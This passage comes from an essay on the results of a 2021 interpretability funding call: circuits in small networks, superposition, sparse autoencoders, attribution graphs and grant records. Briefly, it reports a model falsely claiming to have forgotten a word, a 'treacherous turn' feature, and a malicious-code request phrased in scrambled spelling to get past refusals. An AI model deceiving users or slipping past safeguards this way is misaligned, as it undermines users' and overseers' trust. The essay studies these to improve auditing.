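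The researchers tested this by replacement, as Christiano had recommended. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and using its scores in place of the network's own reduced the error on unseen sums from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This result is much stronger than the curve experiment's, because the replacement did better than the original. The researchers also wrote formulas for 433 of the network's 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

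Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. That is a reasonable claim about the algorithm, but their work did not meet Olah's definitions. Their formulas did not fit 79 of the neurons well. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Nanda and colleagues had described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but had not explained how the neurons turned one into the other, which is the step a proof by induction needs.

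Yip and colleagues supplied that step for a closely related network, which adds modulo 59. They noticed that each neuron's incoming weights have a phase φ, or a position around the circle, and that its outgoing weights have a phase of almost exactly 2φ. This matches an identity from calculus:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over the whole circle, and w is one of the network's frequencies. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the integral. The same explanation held for another 150 networks.

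So researchers took nearly two years to explain the middle of a network that can only add. Even then, the network they explained used a variant of the algorithm from 2023. Researchers call the original the "clock" and the variant the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changes in the training settings can lead networks to learn different circuits for the same sum.

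The same article describes a longer dispute over networks that learn similar puzzles, such as combining two ways of shuffling a few objects. One team proposed an algorithm to cover both addition and shuffling. Another studied shuffling networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then argued that both teams had left much of the internal structure unexplained. Its own account fitted a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not work that way. These researchers were experts who could inspect every weight, and they still missed a lot in very small networks, so an explanation that sounds right is not enough reason to accept a claim about a large one.

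### Turning explanations into proofs

A better test would measure how much an explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed using explanations to prove that a network performs well. Christiano gave the project its initial support.

They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Testing all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, would prove this without any understanding of how the networks work. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

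The researchers found that the networks use a simple method: they give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy the number that gets the most. Someone who knows this can check large groups of inputs together. Wherever the explanation leaves out what a part of the network does, whoever writes the proof has to assume that it behaves in the worst possible way. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof with a strong guarantee.

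| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee of 95.3% is impressive, since it took about four million times less computation than testing everything. But the explanation still missed a lot. The networks were almost always right, yet the last row shows that the best explanation, used in full, could only establish that they were right 70% of the time. The guarantees tended to be better for networks that followed the simple method more closely, which suggests that true explanations do score better on this test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the test for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

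Much of the missing accuracy came from compounding errors. Gross and colleagues simplified several grids of weights and introduced only a small error in each. But when they assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the possible total was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspected there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If so, a strict proof by induction may be out of reach for deep networks even when the theory behind it is right. They suggested that researchers might have to settle for arguments about what typically happens.

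The lack of a specification is a problem here too, because nobody has a version of "do not deceive the user" that is as exact as "pick the largest number".

### When several explanations fit

Olah's definitions seem to assume that a network has one algorithm to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

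There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One is to check that at least one is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task on their own, and found 85. They then tried to label the neurons in each part as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per part that fitted. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly.

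The problem grew with network size. The typical number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

This is a serious problem for anyone who finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and claims it is the mechanism. It is less damaging to Olah's definitions, which are stricter. Most of the 85 circuits leave out some neurons or connections, so they can't explain every parameter. The labels also specify only whether a neuron counts as on or off, whereas a proof by induction has to predict its activation. Méloux and colleagues suggested narrowing the choice by requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out.

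They also asked whether having a single explanation matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and this causes no problems. Having two explanations is a bigger problem for someone auditing a network, because the explanations may agree on every input anyone has tried but disagree about an unusual one. The purpose of the 2021 call was to find out what networks do in cases nobody has tried.

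### Has any network met the standard?

By December 2026, no standard, widely used network appears to have met any of the three definitions. The addition networks come closest. Researchers know their algorithm, can replace much of the network with formulas, and can explain how the neurons carry out the main step in at least one version. Whether this counts depends on whether a network with only 12,769 possible inputs is "non-trivial". They would not satisfy Olah's condition about standard networks.

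For language models, the work nearest to Olah's idea of explaining every parameter is by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They took a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and split each grid of weights W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activations (v) and writes one pattern to the output (u). The method searches for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. Removing any combination of the rest should not change the output. A second procedure tests this by searching for the combinations whose removal would change the output most, which is a much harder test than setting ten neurons to zero.

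Many of the pieces have roles that people can recognise, such as helping to close a bracket or choose between "his" and "her". The researchers edited some of them by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions, with the effect they expected. This is progress on Olah's hope that a theory would predict the effects of changing parameters, and the model is more than a thousand times larger than the curve circuit. However, they traced only a few behaviours in detail, and GPT-3 is about 2,600 times larger than this model.

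Researchers have not settled on a replacement for Olah's definitions either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so two teams can both claim to have such a description and mean different things.

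## What became of the research the call proposed?

In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted for him, Olah proposed three main lines of research: discovering more features and circuits, finding ways to do this in much larger models, and dealing with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. He also suggested four smaller ideas: building models that are easier to interpret, finding out what changes inside when larger models suddenly become much better at a task, comparing two models so that auditors only have to check the differences, and studying the circuits in attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another.

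He also listed five safety questions he especially wanted answered. What controls whether a language model's statements are true? How far does it represent the emotions and beliefs of the people in a conversation? Is it deliberately deceiving users, for example by producing a statement it internally represents as false? How does it learn a new task from the text in its prompt, and could it be running its own search to meet some objective? And how does it store facts, which people might want to extract without relying on the model to be truthful?

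Progress was uneven. By 2024 researchers could extract millions of readable features from a commercial language model, which nobody could do in 2021, but they could only partly trace how those features produce an answer. Much of the best-known work came from Anthropic, with Olah as a co-author, so he carried out a good deal of the research he had proposed.

### Induction heads

The Circuits articles were about an image classifier, but the largest models in 2021 were transformers trained on text. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a layer of neurons then processes whatever has arrived at each token. A head gives every earlier token a score:

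score = xᵀMy

Here x is the list of activations at the current token, y is the list at the earlier token, and M is a grid of learned weights. The head copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. Olah called these circuits quadratic because the score multiplies activations from two tokens. To explain a score, researchers therefore have to consider pairs of features. If 1,000 features could appear at each token, there are a million pairs.

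Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give a simple example of what attention can do. A text mentions Aunt Sally, and later the word "Aunt" appears again. Even a tiny transformer, with two layers of attention heads and no neurons, can predict that "Sally" comes next. It does this in two steps:

1. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The activations at "Sally" now include the fact that the previous word was "Aunt".
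2. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer gives a high score to any token that followed an earlier "Aunt". It finds "Sally" and raises the probability of that word.

The head in the second step is an induction head. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They followed transformers of many sizes through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Removing the heads from small models eliminated most of the gap. In large models, the evidence linking the heads to the gap was mostly correlational.

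The work on induction heads is probably the clearest success for the research direction on features and circuits. Olah had said that results would be especially interesting if they appeared in many models and seemed linked to new abilities, and induction heads meet both conditions. The work is also relevant to three of his other requests, about attention, sudden changes and learning from context.

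It doesn't settle any of them, though. Olah asked about jumps between smaller and larger models, while this jump happens during the training of a single model. An induction head follows a copying rule rather than searching for some objective. That is mildly reassuring about the most worrying explanation of learning from context, but it doesn't rule out large models doing something more elaborate.

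### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons were the bigger obstacle. Olah explained why using bias as a stand-in for a wider class of safety problems. If an auditor found that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, they would probably conclude that the model is biased. But if the "female" neuron responds to wheels, women and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars, nurses and waterfalls, the weight between them might be positive only because cars have wheels. Other neurons overlap with both, so the auditor can't easily tell whether the weight reflects bias.

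Olah's suggested explanation was superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions across many neurons. A small example shows how this works. Suppose a network has to store three features, "female", "wheel" and "tree", but has room for only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

female = (1, 0)

wheel = (−½, √3/2)

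tree = (−½, −√3/2)

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Multiplying a feature's direction by itself this way gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the other two gives cos 120°, or −½, which is the interference.

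| Features present | Readings for female, wheel and tree | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Female and wheel | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference is negative and disappears. When two are present, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

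The triangle works better than dropping a feature only if the features are rare enough. Suppose each is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error, summed over the three features, is then 0.0165. A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the third would have an error of 0.1, about six times as much. But if each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.5625 and the simpler network's is 0.5, so dropping a feature is better.

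Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was usually zero, and trained a small network to squeeze the inputs into fewer dimensions and then recover them:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a list of constants that can cancel small amounts of positive interference. One experiment used 20 features of varying importance and five dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. A version without the step that replaces negatives with zero never stored more than five features.

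The researchers also measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself. If every direction has length 1, this is

share = 1 / (sum of the squared overlaps with every feature, including itself)

In the triangle, each feature's share of a dimension is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. Many features' shares clustered at particular fractions rather than varying smoothly. Some features lay in opposite pairs, with half a dimension each, and others formed triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons.

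This was encouraging for Olah's idea that researchers might "unfold" a network into a larger one without polysemantic neurons, because the larger set of features did exist in the toy networks, though it existed because Elhage and colleagues had put it in the data. They said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks, and suspected the neat geometry was partly a quirk of their set-up.

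### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them from the first network's activations. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it works as follows, where x is a list of activations from the model:

feature activation: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

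loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first line calculates how active each feature is, using learned weights eᵢ and a learned constant bᵢ. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features, plus a constant c. Training minimises the average loss over many inputs. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, weighted by λ.

The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. An input with "female" and "wheel" produces the numbers (½, √3/2). Activations of 1, 1 and 0 for the three features rebuild these numbers exactly, but so do activations of 2, 2 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero. Both sets have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the simpler explanation and the true one.

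A sparse autoencoder can find features that researchers did not specify in advance, which satisfies Olah's condition that methods should be able to find the unexpected. Researchers only have to assume that features are directions and that few are active at once.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on a version with 4,096 features. One of the researchers scored how easy features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't guess what a neuron represented.

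One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of other languages, so anyone studying neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature with closely matching activity (a correlation of 0.91).

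Other features were harder to guess. Three responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. One responded more to letters and another more to digits, but the researchers couldn't explain the third until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a small discovery of the kind Olah was hoping for.

To check how much the features explained, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This preserved 79% of what the neurons contributed to the model's predictions, or 94.5% with 131,072 features. Both figures use a baseline in which the neurons' activations are set to zero, so Christiano's doubt about that baseline applies here too.

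### Features in a commercial model

Templeton and colleagues extended the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. They trained three autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

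Many features were more abstract than those in the small model. One responded to mistakes in computer code, from misspelled names to division by zero. The model predicted an error message when the researchers raised this feature's activation on correct code. When they pushed it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the mistake. Another feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

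"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports a feature close to Olah's nurse example, which responded to discussions of gender imbalance in professions. When asked to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, the model normally offered a mixture of "she" and "he". When the researchers raised the feature to five times its highest observed activation, the model favoured "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession. An auditor could understand this feature without having to make sense of wheels and trees. But the experiment tested an extreme setting, so it doesn't show how much the feature influences ordinary answers.

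The same caution applies to a feature for treacherous turns, the danger that Olah took from Bostrom. It responded to passages about people or companies who behave well until they get what they want. Any model trained on enough fiction and business news would need that concept. Templeton and colleagues made this point too, and wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

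### What the autoencoders miss

About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so were clearly incomplete, because the model could name every London borough but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that they would need about a billion live features to find one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. With the methods they had, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model. Missing rare concepts is a serious weakness for an auditor, because the dangers that nobody has anticipated may well involve them.

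The penalty also distorts the features it finds. Suppose a single feature should have an activation of a, and its direction has length 1. The autoencoder minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The best value is f = a − λ/2, which is always too low. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several groups have proposed changes to reduce it.

A subtler problem is that the features depend on how many the researchers ask for. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature when their autoencoder had 512 features, three when it had 4,096, and more in larger ones. They called this feature splitting and thought it might be harmless, since a small autoencoder could serve as a summary of a large one. Ameisen and colleagues later found it more troublesome. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Larger sets of features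 also tended to contain narrower ones.

Splitting can also cause a general feature to miss some of the cases it should cover. If "Los Angeles" and "New York" get their own features, the feature for American cities may stop responding to those two. Ameisen and colleagues call this absorption. An auditor who turned off what looked like the feature for a dangerous subject could therefore miss the subject's most important cases.

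Researchers have no agreed measure of whether a set of features is right. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately with few active features, but researchers want features that correspond to what the model computes. Doing better on the training objective doesn't necessarily bring them closer to that goal. Sparse autoencoders later had mixed results in tests on practical tasks.

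### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Features alone do not make an algorithm. Researchers also need the circuits between them, which in a large model involves millions of features across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues tackled this with attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another on a single prompt. They build a graph roughly as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons. Each of its features reads the activations in one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
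2. They run the original model on a prompt and record where each attention head looked. They keep these choices fixed.
3. They add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of every later feature. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them.
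5. They remove the features and connections that have little effect on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

After this pruning, a graph can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers' default settings typically cut the number of features by a factor of ten and lost about 20% of the explanation.

When prompted to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined several rules of thumb. Some features estimated the size of the answer. Others responded to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. Together these gave 95. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

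A companion article, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to a wider range of behaviour. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted the article's finding that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line, and suppressing one of them led it to write a different line. The researchers had expected to find no planning, so this is a better example than the CLIP neurons of an algorithm that people found without looking for it.

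The graphs are hypotheses, because the replacement might not compute the answer in the same way as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by suppressing a feature in the original model and watching what changed. The predicted effects of features on one another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects (a perfect ranking would score 1). Predictions were good for the next layer, but errors accumulated over many layers.

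Without the error terms, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than it sounds because the researchers included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match rate doesn't measure whether people understood the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

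Some of the failures matter for safety. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious code, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from, because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts like this one.

Holding the attention heads' choices fixed causes another problem. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model looked there. Choosing where to look is the main function of an induction head, and researchers could already explain that choice in much smaller models. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* extended the graphs by breaking attention scores into contributions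 from pairs of features.

### From one prompt to a whole model

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Auditors also want to know what a model might do on prompts nobody has tried, which requires knowing the weights between features in general. Superposition also complicates these weights. Because millions of features share the same activations, almost every feature has some weight to every other, including many it never appears with. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for understanding whole models. Avoiding it was their main reason for studying single prompts.

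Suppose the auditor in the nurse and doctor example has clean features for "female", "nurse" and "doctor", and finds a negative weight from "female" to "doctor". The weight might reflect bias, or it might be interference, like the −½ between "female" and "wheel" in the triangle. Ameisen and colleagues tried to separate real connections from interference by emphasizing connections between features that are often active together. This helped with many connections, but it works badly for the suppression the auditor needs to check, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one it suppresses.

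Other researchers have adopted the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building them on popular models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, replicated and extended the work. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method instead splits up a model's weights, though so far it has been applied only to a much smaller model.

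Olah had hoped the field would reach large models by finding some structure that greatly simplified the work, such as a few large families of neurons, or a small part that auditors could check instead of the whole model. Nobody has found such a part in a large language model. Progress came mostly from automation instead. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the features and other language models to write descriptions of them. Olah had said in 2021 that automation might prove crucial but would be hard to study at the time.

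### Comparing two models

Companies often produce a new model by training an existing one further. Olah suggested that researchers might list the differences between the two, as programmers do when they review a code change, and check only those for safety problems.

Anthropic researchers proposed a tool for this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the older model, the feature is probably new.

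Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the usual penalty produces false differences between the models being compared. The penalty increases with a feature's length in both models, so training can lower it by shrinking the feature's direction to zero in one model, even when that model represents the concept. They replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features could be active. This removed most of the false differences between a small Google model and its chat version, and left believable ones, including features for false information and for refusing requests.

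That is useful, but an auditor would need more. A false difference wastes time, but a missed one is worse because the auditor would skip the part of the model that had changed. A crosscoder can list changes only in features it has learned, and like other sparse autoencoders, it doesn't learn them all.

### Models that are easier to read

Researchers could train a model to be less tangled instead of untangling an ordinary one. Olah asked whether sparser activations or sparser weights would help, and the answer turned out to be different for each.

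Bricken and colleagues tried sparser activations, to the point where only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explained why with a small example. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three words in the others. Its average loss is

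¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that this approach could not work for language models, which learn by predicting words.

Sparser weights have worked better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could cut the model down to a handful of neurons and attention channels and explain every connection. On average, the circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models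 that predicted text equally well.

These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues did not know how to make them much larger without losing the clarity. They therefore don't meet the milestone Olah had in mind, which required a model as easy to train as an ordinary one. But unlike sparse autoencoders, they offer a circuit made of the model's own weights, with no error terms.

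### How the results compare with what Olah asked for

| Proposal | What would have counted as success | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Discover features and circuits | Circuits that recur across models or explain new abilities | Induction heads, and millions of features in language models |
| Scale up to large models | A structure that makes the work at least ten times simpler, or a small part to audit | Automated search for features and partial traces of single prompts, but no such part |
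| Resolve polysemantic neurons | A way to unfold a network into one without them | A partial unfolding of activations, with interference still in the weights |
| Build interpretable models | Readable circuits at no extra cost | Readable circuits at a very high cost |
| Explain sudden changes | An account of jumps between model sizes, and automatic detection | An account of one jump during training |
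| Compare two models | A list of differences that auditors can check instead of the whole model | Incomplete lists, with fewer false entries than at first |
| Understand circuits in attention | Methods for reasoning about quadratic scores | Good explanations in small models and early methods for large ones |

The five safety questions have partial answers at best. On truth, Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model admits ignorance. Features for "can't answer" are active unless features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. They stay active for an invented name, Michael Batkin. If they are suppressed when the model doesn't know the answer, the model may make something up.

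On mental states, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked it how John feels. The two features that mattered most to its answer, "sad", were one that responded to people wanting time to themselves and one that responded to sadness. This shows that the model represents something about John's emotions. It doesn't show how detailed or accurate the representation is.

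The results on stored facts are similar. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the features that mattered most represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, so the model seemed to go through the intermediate facts. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledged picking a favourable example, and the features show which facts the model used for this prompt, not how its weights store them.

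To study deception, the researchers told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it answered that it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers increased that feature's activation, the model gave the word and said it couldn't really forget. Increasing the activation of a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This is the nearest result here to what Olah wanted, but the researchers already knew the model's claim was false before they examined its features.

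## Who received the money?

Between 2022 and 2025, Open Philanthropy named eight recipients under interpretability, six of them university researchers. None of the eight is a listed author on any of the Circuits articles. Funding for all research directions totaled $14.5 million at first and later rose to $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much of this went to interpretability.

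### Three versions of one list

After choosing the recipients, Open Philanthropy updated the call with a link to "a list of successful proposals". The linked page, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, lists people rather than proposals. Its earliest stored copy dates from around the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy revised the page at least twice, updating the amount in March 2024 and May 2025. In May 2025, the page also appeared under the same title on the website of Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder.

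| Version | Total for all directions | Named under interpretability | Names in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, MacDiarmid, Wang | 24 |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse | 23 |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | Bau, Belilovsky, Belinkov, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse | 24 |

The stored copy of the list from 2022 is missing the heading above its first group of names. Four people in that group were still on the list in 2024, all under "Interpretability", so Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, who were also in the group, almost certainly received interpretability funding too.

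Their names were probably removed for privacy. Open Philanthropy explains in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that in 2023 it stopped naming most individuals who received grants personally, and that it also removed names from some older pages. The changes to the list fit this policy, because all four people without an institution were removed, including two from other directions, while all 20 people with an institution stayed. The total also went up, so there is no sign that anyone lost their funding.

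The list may never have been complete, since every version begins with "recipients include". *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (Technion, 2023) announced in January 2023 that Belinkov, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and David Bau of Northeastern University had won Open Philanthropy funding for a joint project. Belinkov was still missing from the list 14 months later but had appeared by May 2025. If that project was his award under the call, the list left him out for more than a year.

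The total rose by $904,665 between the last two versions, and Belinkov's is the only new name. The increase may be the size of his grant, which would fit under the call's ceiling of $1 million, or it may include money added to someone else's grant or given to a recipient Open Philanthropy did not name.

### Interpretability's share

Of the 24 people named in the May 2025 version, six are listed under interpretability, eight under truthful and honest AI, seven under human feedback, two under measuring risks and one under "other". Across all versions, 28 different people are named, with eight each under interpretability, human feedback and truthful AI. Interpretability therefore did about as well as the two other large directions and much better than measuring risks.

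These counts are a poor guide to how much money went to interpretability. If all 28 people had received the same amount, the interpretability recipients would have got about $4.7 million in total. The true figure could be much lower, because an independent researcher usually costs less than a university lab that employs students. It could also be higher, because eight separate projects could have received up to $8 million under the call's normal limit of $1 million each.

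### What the public record leaves out

Open Philanthropy's list doesn't include project titles, amounts for individual recipients or directions, or the number of applications. Without the number of applications, the counts above are hard to interpret. Eight interpretability recipients would suggest strong enthusiasm if only ten people had applied, but not if 200 had.

Open Philanthropy has published application and award figures elsewhere. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* reports that the funder chose four doctoral students from 397 applicants in the same year as the call. The British government's AI Security Institute gave more detail about the first round of its alignment fund, which received over 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, funded 60 and published a full list of the winners.

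The grantees' six-monthly progress reports would be even more useful. Twenty-four projects lasting two years each would have produced roughly 100 progress and final reports, none of which appears to be public. Readers can look up the recipients' papers, but they can't learn which projects failed or compare the results with what each recipient promised.

Only one of the interpretability projects seems to have a public title. Technion called Belinkov and Bau's project "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". They planned to trace how large language models process knowledge about the world, and to build tools for mapping and controlling it. This overlaps with Olah's question about how models store facts. Belinkov also hoped the work would help people deal with "emergent and unexpected behaviors", which is close to Olah's worry about problems nobody had anticipated.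 The announcement doesn't mention recovering a network's full algorithm.

Such a brief list was normal for Open Philanthropy, which stopped writing in depth about most grants by default in September 2016, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. It still publishes almost all of its grants in some form, and sometimes puts similar ones on a single page, as it did here. *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, published under the organisation's new name, Coefficient Giving, describes much the same practice. Privacy is a good reason to leave out some individuals' names, and perhaps their grant amounts, but a weaker reason to withhold the total for each direction or the number of applications, since neither would identify anyone.

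Open Philanthropy also doesn't seem to have published a review of how the call went. Staff turnover may be part of the reason. Ajeya Cotra, who led its technical AI safety team by 2023, described the changes in *New roles on my team*. Nick Beckstead started the call but left in 2021, before the deadline for proposals. Two colleagues left the same year, including Catherine Olsson, who later studied induction heads at Anthropic. Asya Bergal handled the call along with other smaller grants, and later moved to a different team. Cotra began making grants in late 2022 and spent her first months on emergency funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's charitable fund had supported many AI safety researchers.

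Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022. If her figure includes the $14.5 million from the request for proposals, that process accounted for more than half of the total. Open Philanthropy never publicly assessed the process.

### Had any of them worked on circuits?

Among the recipients, Bau's earlier work was probably the closest to Olah's. He worked as a software engineer for about two decades, at companies including Microsoft and Google, before starting a doctorate at MIT in 2015. His thesis was titled "Dissection of Deep Neural Networks". *Network Dissection*, one of his early projects with colleagues, matched individual neurons in image models with visual concepts that people had already labelled.

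This work shares Olah's interest in what single neurons respond to, but the researchers began with a fixed list of concepts, while Olah wanted methods that could find things nobody had thought to list. They also described what a neuron detects without working out how the weights make it do so. Bau later did more with weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), he and his colleagues edited the rules an image generator had learned, and in 2021 he helped apply a similar idea to image classifiers.

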